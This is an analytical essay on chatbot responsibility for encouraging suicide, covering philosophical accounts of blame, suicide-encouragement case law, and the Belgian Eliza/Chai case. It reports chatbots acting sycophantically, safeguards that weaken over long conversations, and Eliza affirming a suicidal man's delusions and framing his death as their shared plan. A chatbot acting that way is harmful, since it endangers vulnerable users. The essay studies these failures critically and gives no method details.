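# Whether a chatbot is morally responsible for not encouraging suicide, and what counts as actively encouraging it

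## What it means to hold a chatbot responsible

Anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, or find a local helpline elsewhere through the directory Find A Helpline.

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. People use them for homework and coding, and also to talk about their lives, including whether to go on living. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people have died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot, and several families have sued the companies, alleging that the chatbot expressed approval of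 the person's plan or helped with it.

Whether a chatbot is responsible for not encouraging suicide involves two questions. The first is which of the program, the company that trained the model and the company that offers it to the public, if any, owes users a duty to ensure that the chatbot does not encourage them to die. The second is who is to blame when it does. Answering the first question does not settle the second, because a party can fail in a duty and still have a good excuse.

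### Duty and blame

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to make sure that something does or does not happen. People have backward-looking responsibility for something that has already happened when others can rightly blame them or call them to account for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* calls these "prospective" and "retrospective" responsibility, and uses the example of a ship's captain to show how they connect. The captain has a duty to keep the ship safe. If it sinks, people hold the captain responsible because they think more care might have prevented the wreck.

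Because blame depends on duty in this way, people who disagree about the duty will disagree about the blame, even if they agree about what was said in the chat. Suppose a chatbot stays friendly and neutral while a user talks about dying. An observer who thinks nobody had a duty to do more than avoid pressuring the user will find no fault, while one who thinks the company had a duty to try to dissuade the user will find a serious fault.

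Owing compensation is also different from being to blame. A customer who slips and breaks a vase may owe the shopkeeper some compensation without having done anything blameworthy. Likewise, a company could owe a family compensation for a death that was not its fault.

Causing a death is also different from being morally responsible for it. A faulty gasket that causes a breakdown is only causally responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but their ignorance counts against blaming them. So even a chat log proving that a chatbot's words moved someone to act would establish only causal responsibility, not whether the chatbot was to blame.

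Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an act only if they knew, or could have known, what might result from it and had control over it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential account of control requires that the process that led to the act be the person's own and be able to respond to reasons for acting differently. Someone under hypnosis fails this test because they would do the same thing whatever reasons there were. The process need not register every good reason, but the reasons it does register must form an intelligible pattern and include moral ones. Philosophers dispute whether any program meets these conditions.

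The philosopher Gary Watson called the two ways to escape blame excuse and exemption. A guest who steps on your foot by accident has an excuse, but you can still demand that they take care. A toddler is exempt because nobody can reasonably demand better. A company may offer the excuse that it could not have foreseen a certain reply from its chatbot. The natural defense of the chatbot itself is that it is exempt. If that defense succeeds, the chatbot has neither guilt nor duties, and the duty not to encourage suicide must rest with the people and companies that make and run it.

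A company can do much of what we ask of a responsible agent. It has no mind of its own to feel remorse, but organisations do adopt policies, follow rules and explain their past decisions, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) holds AI companies to a deliberately modest standard, which is to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee contributing to harm. On this view, it is enough that a company can foresee the general kind of harm and can still change the product after release, even if it cannot foresee what its chatbot will write to a particular user. This makes a good case for a general duty, but it settles less about responsibility for any single death, because the standard requires only reasonable steps, and a company can take those and still have a chatbot that contributes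 to harm.

Van de Poel and Sand (2018) argue in *Varieties of responsibility* that blaming innovators for failures makes them less willing to learn about defects and to take on forward-looking responsibility. They think that carefully distinguishing kinds of responsibility can ease the conflict between assigning blame and encouraging innovators to learn and take responsibility. Still, a firm that expects to be blamed for every fault it discovers has a motive not to look for faults.

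### Encouraging, helping and standing by

The duty not to encourage suicide is a negative duty, meaning a duty not to harm. A duty to argue against suicide, offer a helpline or alert someone would be a positive duty, meaning a duty to help.

The philosopher Philippa Foot connected this pair with the difference between doing and allowing harm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* covers in detail. Suppose a garden fire destroys a neighbour's fence. Foot counts me as doing harm if I initiated it by lighting the fire, or sustained it by throwing on more wood when the fire was dying down. She counts me as allowing harm if I enabled it by taking away a metal sheet that was keeping the flames off the fence, or forbore to prevent it by watching from the window with a hose at hand.

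A chatbot passively enables suicide when it makes suicide easier, or leaves it unopposed, without urging it, for example by answering a practical question or by continuing to chat pleasantly after the user has mentioned dying. This is broader than Foot's sense of enabling. A chatbot actively encourages suicide when it says something that gives a person a reason to end their life, urges them to do it, or approves of it, though exactly where active encouragement begins is contested.

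The difference between acting and keeping still is the wrong place to draw the line. Foot gives the counterexample of an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up. The mistake is even easier to make with chatbots, because a chatbot answers almost every message, and its "silence" about suicide is a reply about something else.

Removing a barrier to harm normally counts as allowing harm, but in Fiona Woollard's refinement of Foot's account, it can count as doing harm when the barrier belonged to the victim. A suicidal person's own fear, doubt or thought of a sister may well be keeping them alive. If this reluctance is a barrier in Woollard's sense, a reply that talks the person out of it does harm, even though they wanted to die before the conversation began.

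James Rachels thought that the distinction between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in itself. He imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead. One kills the boy. The other plans to kill him but finds him already dying by accident and lets him die. Rachels judged the two men equally bad. Warren Quinn replied that killing and letting die differ in what it takes to justify them. On his view, doing harm needs much stronger reasons than allowing it, but an unjustified letting-die can be just as bad as an unjustified killing. If Quinn is right, a company that shows its chatbot was passive must also have a good reason for the passivity to clear itself.

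Such reasons are harder to find for a chatbot than for a person. Woollard argues that people are permitted to stand by because others could otherwise make endless claims on their bodies and belongings. A chatbot gives up no free time by staying with someone in distress, and adding a helpline number takes almost no effort. The main drawbacks of stepping in are false alarms, lost privacy and the risk that people stop confiding.

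The negative duty not to encourage suicide faces a harder problem. On Quinn's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, harming someone is wrong unless that person wishes it, and a user in crisis may say that they do. Defenders of the duty have to explain why this does not release the chatbot from it. The wish may be passing or divided, a symptom of illness, or partly a product of the conversation.

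### How a reply comes about

Since blame requires control, it matters who controls which part of a reply.

The developer, the company that trains the model, controls the first stages of making a chatbot. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from patterns in material the developer has selected. In post-training, the developer trains it to give useful answers and decline some requests. Testing before release comes next, then monitoring afterwards, in the sequence that OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lays out. Much of what a model learns about handling suicide comes from post-training. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift to supportive language.

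Post-training can also make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with and flatter its user. People who rate a model's answers often prefer agreeable ones, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree. Voinea and colleagues describe chatbots as highly sycophantic and suggest that this may strengthen a user's sense of dealing with someone who cares. Sycophancy is dangerous when a user writes that everyone would be better off without them, because the model tends to go along with the user's view even though it has no particular leaning towards suicide.

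The operator's instructions come next. The operator is the company that offers the chatbot to the public, often the developer but sometimes another firm that uses the developer's model. Its instructions precede the conversation, are normally invisible to users, and can give the chatbot a name, a personality and a list of subjects to avoid.

The model's reply also depends on the conversation so far, including the user's earlier messages and the model's own replies. Users control what they write and can use it to shape the model's behavior a great deal. Voinea and colleagues discuss a woman who had ChatGPT play a boyfriend whose character she had specified. But much of the record is the model's own output, and the company decides how much of it to carry forward. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes from earlier chats,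 which allow the model to treat an ordinary-looking request differently when the user has recently shown signs of distress. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken over long exchanges, so that a model might point to a hotline at the first mention of suicide and, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have ruled out. The company has since worked on this, and in May 2026 it reported a 50% improvement in safe responses on long test conversations about suicide and self-harm.

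The model uses all this material to calculate a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The same conversation can therefore produce different replies on different runs. The developer or the operator sets how random the draw is, but no person chooses the wording of the reply.

This randomness is a weaker defence than it looks. If one reply in ten thousand goes badly wrong, nobody can predict which one, but a company that serves a million replies can expect about a hundred failures. Aristotle argued that a drunk man may have lost control of himself and still be to blame for getting drunk. Similarly, a company that had no control over a particular sentence may still be responsible for releasing a system with that failure rate.

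Many services add a classifier, a separate program that scores messages or draft replies for risk. The operator decides what happens when a score is high. OpenAI's systems can block the reply or pass the conversation to a different model. OpenAI may also notify the parents of a teenager with a linked account after its systems and trained reviewers find signs of serious self-harm.

The threshold for flagging a message is the difficult choice. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A classifier that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 450 true alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more people in danger. These proportions bear on the knowledge condition for blame. A flag in a company's records shows that its software detected something,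 but whether the company knew that a particular person was at risk depends on how many other flags it had and whether anyone reviewed that one.

### From a wish to be dead to a plan with intent

Clinicians distinguish several kinds of suicidal ideation, or thoughts of ending one's life. The mildest is a passive wish to be dead. In the Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2008), a screening questionnaire, this includes the wish to fall asleep and not wake up. Active ideation is the thought of ending one's own life. A person with a plan has worked out how or when to do it, and a person with intent means to act. Someone can have a detailed plan for years without intending to use it, or intend to die without having a plan. Clinicians also ask about preparations and past attempts, and the answers help them judge how severe and immediate the risk is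 and how much support the person needs, according to Columbia Psychiatry's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)*.

The negative duty plausibly holds at every stage, since approval can turn a vague wish to die into a firmer intention. Positive duties seem to grow with the danger. A person who sometimes hopes not to wake up may mostly want to be heard, and may take an instant referral as a refusal to listen. A person who names a day needs contact with another human being soon. The stage also changes what other messages mean, because a practical question that would be innocent from a crime novelist is more worrying after a statement of intent. The more plainly the user describes the danger, the less plausibly a company can claim that it had no way of knowing.

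Experts do not fully agree on the right reply, even when they can read the conversation. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether responses about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide were desirable, they reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. Coin tosses would match half the time, so clinicians share a loose standard.

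## Michelle Carter and William Melchert-Dinkel: how courts treat people who encourage suicide

English common law treated suicide as self-murder, a felony, so anyone who helped or encouraged another person's suicide was also guilty of murder, as the Supreme Court of California explained in *In re Joseph G* (1983). Parliament abolished the offence of suicide in England and Wales in 1961, and by 1983 no American state treated suicide as a crime. Without an underlying crime, a person who encouraged suicide could not be convicted as an accomplice, as someone who encourages a burglary can be. Most legislatures responded by making participation in suicide a separate offence, usually with a lighter sentence than murder.

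Courts have disagreed about what counts as participating in a suicide. In *The Puzzle of Inciting Suicide*, the criminal law scholars Binder and Chiesa (2019) found that only a few American statutes prohibit encouragement alone, and that courts have often required tangible help even under those. A Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter in 2017. Binder and Chiesa found no earlier American case in which a court had convicted someone of homicide purely for verbally encouraging a person who then intentionally ended their life.

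### Commonwealth v. Carter

Carter was 17 and Conrad Roy was 18 when he died by suicide on 12 July 2014. She described him as her boyfriend, but they rarely met and mostly communicated by text and phone. Roy had attempted suicide several times, and each time he had given up or sought rescue. Carter at first urged him to get professional help. In June 2014 she asked him to come with her to a hospital where she was about to have treatment herself. After he refused, she began encouraging him to kill himself.

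Over the next few weeks she helped him plan how, where and when he would die. When he worried about his parents and sisters, she told him that they would get over it and that she would look after them. When he put it off, she accused him of not meaning it and got him to promise he would do it. She also threatened to get him help if he did not.

Carter and Roy spoke twice by phone on the evening of his death, for more than forty minutes each time. Nobody recorded the calls, but Carter described them two months later in a text to a friend. Roy had become frightened and broken off the attempt, she had told him to go back, and he had gone back. She stayed on the line and could hear that he was in danger, but did not call emergency services or his family, or tell him to stop.

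Carter gave up her right to a jury, so a juvenile court judge, Lawrence Moniz, decided the case. He found that her conduct in the two weeks before the phone calls was wanton and reckless, which in Massachusetts means intentional conduct with a high likelihood of causing someone else substantial harm. But he found that the prosecution had not proved that this conduct caused the death, because Roy had done the research, made the preparations and begun the attempt himself. The judge called this a "chain of self-causation" and found that Roy broke it when he stopped. Carter then told him to go back, knowing his doubts and fears, and the judge found that this instruction caused his death.

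The verdict therefore depended heavily on Roy's hesitation. Weeks of planning, reassurance and pressure did not amount to homicide, and Carter would apparently have been acquitted for the same messages if Roy had never stopped on the last evening. In Fiona Woollard's terms, Carter removed a barrier that belonged to Roy, namely his fear.

The judge gave no weight to the possibility that Roy would have tried again another day. He cited an 1816 Massachusetts case, *Commonwealth v. Bowen*, in which the state charged a prisoner with murder for urging the man in the next cell to kill himself hours before he was due to be publicly executed. The jury acquitted the prisoner, but the court had instructed it that persuading someone to kill himself could be homicide even if he had only hours to live. By this reasoning, a defendant is not excused because the person would probably have died soon anyway.

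The courts next considered Carter's silence. Bystanders generally have no legal duty to rescue a stranger, but Massachusetts courts impose one on people whose own actions have put someone's life at risk. Carter had breached her negative duty not to harm Roy by sending him back into danger, so she had a positive duty to take reasonable steps to get him out, such as making a phone call or giving him one more instruction. Some critics think the courts were wrong to find any duty to rescue here.

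In *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter* (2019), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld Carter's conviction and denied that it rested solely on her failure to act. In 2016, the same court had allowed the case to go to trial, finding the "coercive quality" of her final instruction sufficient in the circumstances. Her silence made her position worse, but a court probably would not have convicted her for the silence alone.

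Carter's lawyers argued that words spoken from miles away cannot cause a death when the person who dies chooses to act on them. Ordinarily, a victim's independent choice breaks the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the death. The court answered that Roy's choice was not independent, because Carter had overpowered his will. It relied on the weeks of constant pressure, his fragile mental state and her "virtual" presence by phone. It also stressed that she was his girlfriend and his closest, if not only, confidant, which suggests that the same words from a stranger might not have been enough.

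The reasoning is weakest on coercion. When Judge Moniz explained his verdict, he never said that Carter had coerced Roy. The higher court inferred coercion from his finding that she had caused the death, then relied on it to reject her claim that she had merely encouraged him. The only account of what she said at the decisive moment is her own text to a friend. Her earlier messages make that account believable, but they do not show how hard she pressed him on the phone. A chatbot's words are normally logged, so a court could more easily establish what it said and concentrate on how the words affected the user.

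Carter also argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected her. The court replied that manslaughter law punishes reckless conduct that causes death, whether or not it consists of words. It added that its ruling did not cover general discussion of suicide, or a doctor's or relative's conversations with a mature, terminally ill adult. Carter received a 15-month sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in January 2020, and she left prison that year, according to a report for the Connecticut General Assembly (2020).

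### Advising, encouraging and assisting in Minnesota

William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota man, went on suicide websites posing as a female nurse who also wanted to die. In 2005 he befriended Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old from Coventry, England, and in 2008 Nadia Kajouji, a 19-year-old student in Ottawa. He was warm and understanding with both, and falsely claimed that he would end his own life too. He gave Drybrough practical instructions. Kajouji already had a plan, and he repeatedly tried and failed to talk her into a different one. Both died by suicide.

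Minnesota law then applied to anyone who "intentionally advises, encourages, or assists" another person's suicide. The trial court found that Melchert-Dinkel had intentionally advised and encouraged both suicides. The Minnesota Supreme Court reversed the convictions in *State of Minnesota vs. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) because the bans on advising and encouraging suicide violated the First Amendment.

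The court first considered whether the speech fell into any category that the First Amendment leaves unprotected. The speech was not incitement to imminent lawless action, because suicide is not illegal. Speech that is an integral part of a crime is also unprotected, and the state argued that Melchert-Dinkel's words were part of the crime of assisting suicide. The court called this circular, since the words were themselves the alleged crime. The Massachusetts court could avoid this problem because its manslaughter law does not mention speech. The Minnesota court also rejected the state's argument that the speech was fraud, because Melchert-Dinkel had lied but had not gained money or anything else of material value.

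Minnesota could therefore keep its law only if the law was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Preserving life is a compelling interest, so the court had to decide whether the law was narrow enough. It considered each of the law's verbs separately, using dictionary definitions.

The court defined assisting as helping, by providing someone with what they need for a purpose, advising as informing, and encouraging as giving courage, confidence or hope. It thought that only assisting has a direct causal connection to a death. A ban on advising or encouraging could also cover someone who discusses suicide with a friend and defends it as a reasonable choice, which is an opinion on a matter of public concern. So the court struck out "advises" and "encourages", kept "assists", and sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether Melchert-Dinkel had assisted.

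The majority held that words alone can assist a suicide if they instruct a particular person in how to die. Justice Page dissented on this point. He agreed that the other two verbs, "advises" and "encourages", had to be struck from the statute, but he thought that assisting requires something more concrete, such as supplying materials, because otherwise it would include advising. He had a point, since if advising means informing, then telling someone how to die is both advice and assistance. The majority seems to distinguish information that a person needs in order to act from everything else a speaker might say. On that reading, the case concerning Drybrough was stronger than the one concerning Kajouji, who did not adopt the plan that Melchert-Dinkel pressed on her.

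The two states' rules cover different conduct. Carter's instruction to go back gave Roy resolve but no practical help, so it would be hard to call it assistance under Minnesota's rule, although her earlier help with planning might qualify. Melchert-Dinkel gave practical instructions, but the opinion does not describe him overpowering anyone's will in the last moments, so a Massachusetts judge might well have found him reckless without finding that he caused either death.

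Minnesota's rule also fits poorly with the distinction between active encouragement and passive enabling. The state may still punish speech like a chatbot's neutral answer to a practical question, which only enables suicide. Yet the surviving part of the statute does not cover a chatbot that actively encourages suicide by telling a user that dying would be a beautiful decision. The court was deciding what a state may prohibit, however, so its ruling leaves the moral question open. The judges had no doubt that what Melchert-Dinkel did was depraved.

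### An organisation as defendant

Final Exit Network is a nonprofit that campaigns for a right to die and counsels members with incurable conditions. In January 2007 one member, Doreen Dunn, asked for its help. She was a 57-year-old Minnesota woman who had lived with chronic pain for about a decade. The network's representatives interviewed her and gave her information about how to die, and its medical director approved her application. She died in May with the medical director and an "exit guide" beside her, though neither physically took part.

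At the trial in 2015, the network asked the judge to tell the jury that assisting means "tangible physical assistance". The judge refused and told the jury that words could be enough if the speaker directed them at Dunn and they enabled her to take her own life, but that "mere comfort or support" was not enough. The jury convicted. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in *State of Minnesota vs. Final Exit Network, Inc* (2016). The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year, so the conviction and a $30,000 fine stood (MPR News, *U.S. Supreme Court won't hear Minnesota assisted suicide case*, 2017).

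The defendant was the network itself. The guide had died before the trial, and the medical director testified under immunity. No one could testify directly about what the guide had said on an earlier visit to Dunn's home, so the jury heard about the network's general policies and practices for such visits. This approach could help anyone trying to hold a company responsible for something no single employee can explain. But the network's representatives knew what Dunn was planning, and the network, unlike an ordinary chatbot company, offered as a matter of policy to prepare its members for death.

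The network also objected that a book or website containing the same information would have been legal. The Court of Appeals replied that the statute covers only speech aimed at a specific individual. A chatbot has features of both kinds of speech. Its answers may come from books and websites, but it gives them to one person, often after that person has described their situation. In this respect, its reply is more like a guide's advice than a book. A defence lawyer could still argue that speech is aimed at someone only if the speaker intends to reach them.

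### Why inciting suicide puzzles criminal lawyers

Binder and Chiesa trace these uneven results to two ways of thinking about suicide. On a utilitarian view, suicide is usually a harm that the law should try to prevent. Depression makes people pessimistic about treatment, and people generally give too much weight to present misery and underestimate how well they will adapt to misfortune. They may also undervalue the grief their deaths would cause. Encouraging suicide makes a harmful mistake more likely, so it makes sense to deter it.

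On a libertarian view, a competent person's decision to die is theirs to make and does not wrong them. Someone who encourages it is only offering an opinion, and opinions and information usually make a person's choice freer. Encouragement is wrong, on this view, only if it impairs the person's autonomy.

Utilitarians and libertarians define causation differently. Utilitarians hold that people cause any probable result that would not have happened without their act, so Carter caused Roy's death. Libertarians hold that if someone else later acts voluntarily, that act is the cause. On their view Roy caused his own death unless Carter had deprived him of a voluntary choice, and the Massachusetts court decided roughly that she had.

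Neither view explains very well why Carter received a 15-month prison term for involuntary manslaughter. If she killed Roy, she arguably did so on purpose, and purposeful killing can be murder, with a possible life sentence. But if Roy made a free choice, she didn't kill anyone.

Binder and Chiesa interpret the statutes against assisting suicide as a similar compromise. They argue that the law does not punish the suicidal person because the act is justified to the extent that it was freely chosen and excused to the extent that it was not. The helper is thus an accomplice to something that is partly a right and partly a wrong, which explains why the penalty is lower than for homicide. It does not explain why a state would punish help but not encouragement, since American law generally treats encouraging a crime as enough to make someone an accomplice. Binder and Chiesa see that exemption as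 a concession to liberty and free speech.

The libertarian case rests partly on the speaker's interest in speaking freely, and that part doesn't apply to a program with no interests. But users still have an interest in hearing facts and opinions, and a strict rule might still stop chatbots from discussing death honestly with people who have good reason to think about it.

### Laws against encouragement itself

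Encouraging suicide is a crime in England and Wales under section 2 of the *Suicide Act 1961*. Under the version in force since February 2010, a person commits the offence if they do an act "capable of encouraging or assisting" suicide or attempted suicide and intend it to encourage or assist.

The first element is very wide. Nobody has to die or even attempt suicide, and the defendant need not know who the other person is. Threats and pressure count as encouragement, and a whole course of conduct can count as one act, so a prosecutor could rely on a long conversation as well as a single message. The messages that Carter and Melchert-Dinkel sent would easily satisfy this element. The main limits are that prosecutors must prove intention and, as the Crown Prosecution Service's *Suicide* (2010) explains, that the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to any prosecution. The maximum sentence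 is 14 years.

Under section 401 of the California Penal Code (2024), anyone who "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages" another person to commit suicide is guilty of a felony. The section exempts actions that comply with the state's End of Life Option Act. The Minnesota court struck "advises" and "encourages" from that state's law, but its rulings do not bind California. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died after months of conversations with ChatGPT, rely on section 401 in their civil suit against OpenAI.

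The law dates from 1873, but courts had said little about it by 1983, when the Supreme Court of California heard the case of Joseph G., a 16-year-old who had survived a suicide pact with a friend. Earlier decisions treated a defendant who took part in the fatal act as active and guilty of murder, and one who merely furnished the means as passive and guilty of aiding suicide. The court declined to apply this test mechanically to a genuine pact in which both boys faced the same danger at the same moment, and held that Joseph had at most violated section 401. Under the active-passive test, even a person who deliberately hands over the means of death is passive, so a chatbot that only produces text would be too, however hard it urged the user on.

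### A speaker without intentions

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have just broken off a suicide attempt, and the chatbot replies that they should go through with it. Suppose also that the chatbot has no intentions. The table shows how each rule would apply to the chatbot itself.

| Rule | What the speaker must do | State of mind | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, involuntary manslaughter | Cause the death, in Carter's case by overpowering the person's will | Intentional conduct whose danger the speaker knew or an ordinary person would have seen | Intentional conduct |
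| Minnesota, assisting suicide | Give a specific person what they need for suicide | Intention | Intention, and also assistance, since the reply supplies only resolve |
| England and Wales, section 2 | Do an act capable of encouraging or assisting | Intention to encourage or assist | Intention |
| California, section 401 | Aid, advise or encourage | Deliberateness | Deliberateness |

The program would not be liable under any of these laws, and under the English and Californian rules that is only because it lacks intent. Massachusetts law comes closest to making it liable, because involuntary manslaughter requires no wish to cause harm. A court may judge recklessness by what an ordinary person would have realised, so failing to understand the danger is not in itself a defence. But the speaker must still have acted intentionally, which a program without intentions cannot do.

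A company acts on purpose in the sense that people decide to release its chatbot and how to train it. But it will hardly ever intend a user's suicide, so prosecuting it under the English or Californian law would usually fail too. The English Act covers someone who arranges for another "person" to do the encouraging, but this does not obviously include a chatbot. A prosecutor would probably have to treat the company's own release or instructions as the criminal act, and prove that the company meant them to encourage suicide. Someone who set up a chatbot to persuade people to kill themselves would meet that test.

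Recklessness fits a careless company better, but the prosecution would have to show a high likelihood of substantial harm. Whether a rare failure counts as a high risk depends on whether the court considers a single user or all users. The prosecution would also have to prove causation, which in *Carter* rested on evidence of a long campaign of pressure and an instruction at the decisive moment.

The legal scholar Clay Calvert argues that even in involuntary manslaughter cases, courts should protect speech urging suicide unless it meets the constitutional test for incitement, which requires specific intent. His proposal needs some adjustment, since the Minnesota court held that suicide is not the "lawless action" the test refers to. The proposal would protect people who say something rash to a friend, but it would also shield almost every chatbot company from manslaughter liability, however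 careless the company had been.

Carter's duty to call for help may apply to companies more easily. It arose because she had put Roy in danger and had reason to know that he was still in it, whether or not she wanted him to die. A company would be in a similar position if its chatbot had urged a user toward suicide and an employee had then read the conversation while there was still time to act. If nobody had read it, it would be unclear whether the company had the knowledge that Carter had.

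## Eliza on the Chai app: whether a program can be blamed for what it says

Courts have judged people who encouraged suicide, and one organisation that acted through people. In early 2023 a Belgian man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot for six weeks, and nobody has shown that a person wrote any of the replies he received.

### Six weeks of conversation

The story comes from La Libre's interview with the man's widow, *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (2023). The Belgian newspaper called the couple Pierre and Claire to protect their two young children. Pierre was a health researcher in his thirties. Over about two years he had become obsessed with climate change, withdrawn from his family and turned to religion. He had also come to believe that only technology and artificial intelligence could prevent a catastrophe. During an earlier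 bad period, Claire had urged him to go to an emergency department, where a psychiatrist saw no reason to admit or treat him.

Eliza was the default character on Chai, an app on which people chat with invented personalities. Pierre first talked with it about overpopulation and the limits of economic growth. La Libre's journalist, who read the logs, found that Eliza went along with nearly all of Pierre's reasoning and never contradicted him. It told him that his wife and children were dead, that it felt he loved it more than he loved Claire, and that the two of them would live "as one person, in paradise". Pierre suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity.

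In their last exchange, Eliza asked him why, if he wanted to die, he had not done it sooner. He said he had probably not been ready. Eliza asked whether he still wanted to join it, and he said yes. Claire is convinced that he would still be alive without these conversations, and a psychiatrist who had treated him agrees, according to Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* (2023).

The public has seen very little of the chat log. Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the Flemish broadcaster VRT, had heard of the case weeks before La Libre published it. He explained in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* (2023) why VRT did not join the interview. VRT had asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had a history of psychological problems, psychosis or medication, and the intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive. Verheyden thought the published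 excerpt showed, at most, that the chatbot did not stop Pierre.

That is too generous to Eliza, because asking a suicidal man why he has waited, and whether he still wants to join you, treats his death as a shared plan. Still, Eliza never tells Pierre to die in the published lines, and they don't show who first suggested that death would unite them, or how Eliza answered when he spoke of suicide on other days. Later accounts go further than this evidence. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, writes that the chatbot encouraged the man to kill himself and meet it in heaven, which is a fair guess at what the whole log contains.

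Mieke De Ketelaere, the AI expert who put the family in touch with La Libre, suspected that people were using the chatbot to amuse themselves at Pierre's expense. She told Lovens (2023), in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, that her suspicion came from exclamation marks and phrases such as "Work sucks". But a language model trained on casual conversation produces such phrases by itself. She also learned that developers on the platform could not type replies live, though they could feed in extracts from human conversations.

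Chai Research, the company behind the app, responded quickly. Its co-founder William Beauchamp told Vice (*He Would Still Be Here*, 2023) that staff had "worked around the clock" to show a helpful notice beneath any conversation about something unsafe. Vice then tested the app by asking for help to die, and the app still supplied very harmful material.

### Whether Eliza did wrong

Anyone would agree that Eliza's replies were bad for Pierre. But Eliza itself did wrong only if it was a moral agent, a being that can have duties and can rightly be praised or blamed.

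Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders made a well-known case for counting some programs as moral agents in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state on its own, and can change the rules it follows based on experience. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. None of this requires a mind, feelings or free will. Whether something qualifies also depends on the level of detail at which an observer describes it. Eliza seemed to Pierre to get to know him and adapt, while an engineer would have seen a model applying a fixed set of numbers to a lengthening text.

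Floridi and Sanders can use this wide definition because they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable if it is the source of some good or evil, and responsible if it also deserves praise or blame. On their view, Eliza could be accountable without being responsible, and the right response would be to modify, disconnect or delete it.

But engineers do the same to any faulty machine, and a manufacturer that recalls a car for faulty brakes does not hold the brakes accountable. Floridi and Sanders can answer that brakes do not adapt, but they still need to explain why adapting turns a defect into a moral failing. Their view does support acting early, since an investigator can identify a chatbot as a source of harm and take it offline before anyone has settled who is to blame.

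In *Computer systems: Moral entities but not moral agents* (2006), Deborah Johnson starts from a traditional account of action. An agent has beliefs, desires and an intention to act, and the intention causes the agent to do something that affects someone. Johnson grants that a computer's internal states can cause behaviour that harms people. But she denies that a computer ever intends to act, because she thinks such an intention arises from an agent's freedom.

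In her view, a computer system's behaviour is part of what its designers and users do, because designers build their purposes into it and users bring their own. She therefore does not treat computers as neutral tools. This describes Eliza fairly well. Chai had adapted the openly available model GPT-J, and its other co-founder, Thomas Rianlan, told Vice that the company itself had done all the work of making it "more emotional, fun and engaging". Pierre, as the user, brought his fears and his faith to the conversations.

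Johnson's account works less well for words that fit nobody's purpose. Chai presumably did not want Eliza to tell a father that his children were dead, and an aim like keeping users engaged is too general to explain that sentence. The more a system learns from examples instead of following written rules, the less its designers' purposes explain any one thing it does.

In *Moral zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they feel nothing. She compares them to the zombies that philosophers of mind imagine, which behave exactly as people do but experience nothing. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, which requires valuing something, and a being that feels nothing cannot value anything. It also cannot understand what it means to inflict pain, because that requires having felt pain. An algorithm's "values" are only items on a list, perhaps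 with a number beside each.

One objection to Véliz is that people hold companies responsible even though companies feel nothing. She can reply that companies consist of people who do feel. A harder objection to answer is that people learn much of what they know about morality from others. Someone who has never wanted to die can learn this way why nobody should encourage a despairing person to commit suicide. Véliz can accept this, because she requires only some experience of suffering, not the same suffering. But her critics will want to know why reading millions of first-hand descriptions could never substitute for that experience.

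Recent work on language models mostly agrees with Johnson and Véliz. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) denies that current models have moral competence in the strong sense, which would include concern for others. Keshet (2026) argues more fully, in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, that moral responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to what it does. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and must regard its actions as its own. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because the reading means something only to the people who look at it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's words, and that drawing the next word at random varies the output without making it a choice. On this view, Eliza's false statements to Pierre about his family were malfunctions rather than lies.

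Keshet considers an objection based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that moral responsibility needs only a process that responds to reasons. Keshet replies that models follow statistical patterns and do not recognise reasons as reasons. This reply nearly assumes its conclusion, since neurons follow patterns too, and current models often change an answer when given a good reason. In reinforcement learning, which Chai used, a model produces its own replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so Keshet is also wrong to say that models do not sample replies during training. This does not make Eliza any guiltier, because the company decided what scored well.

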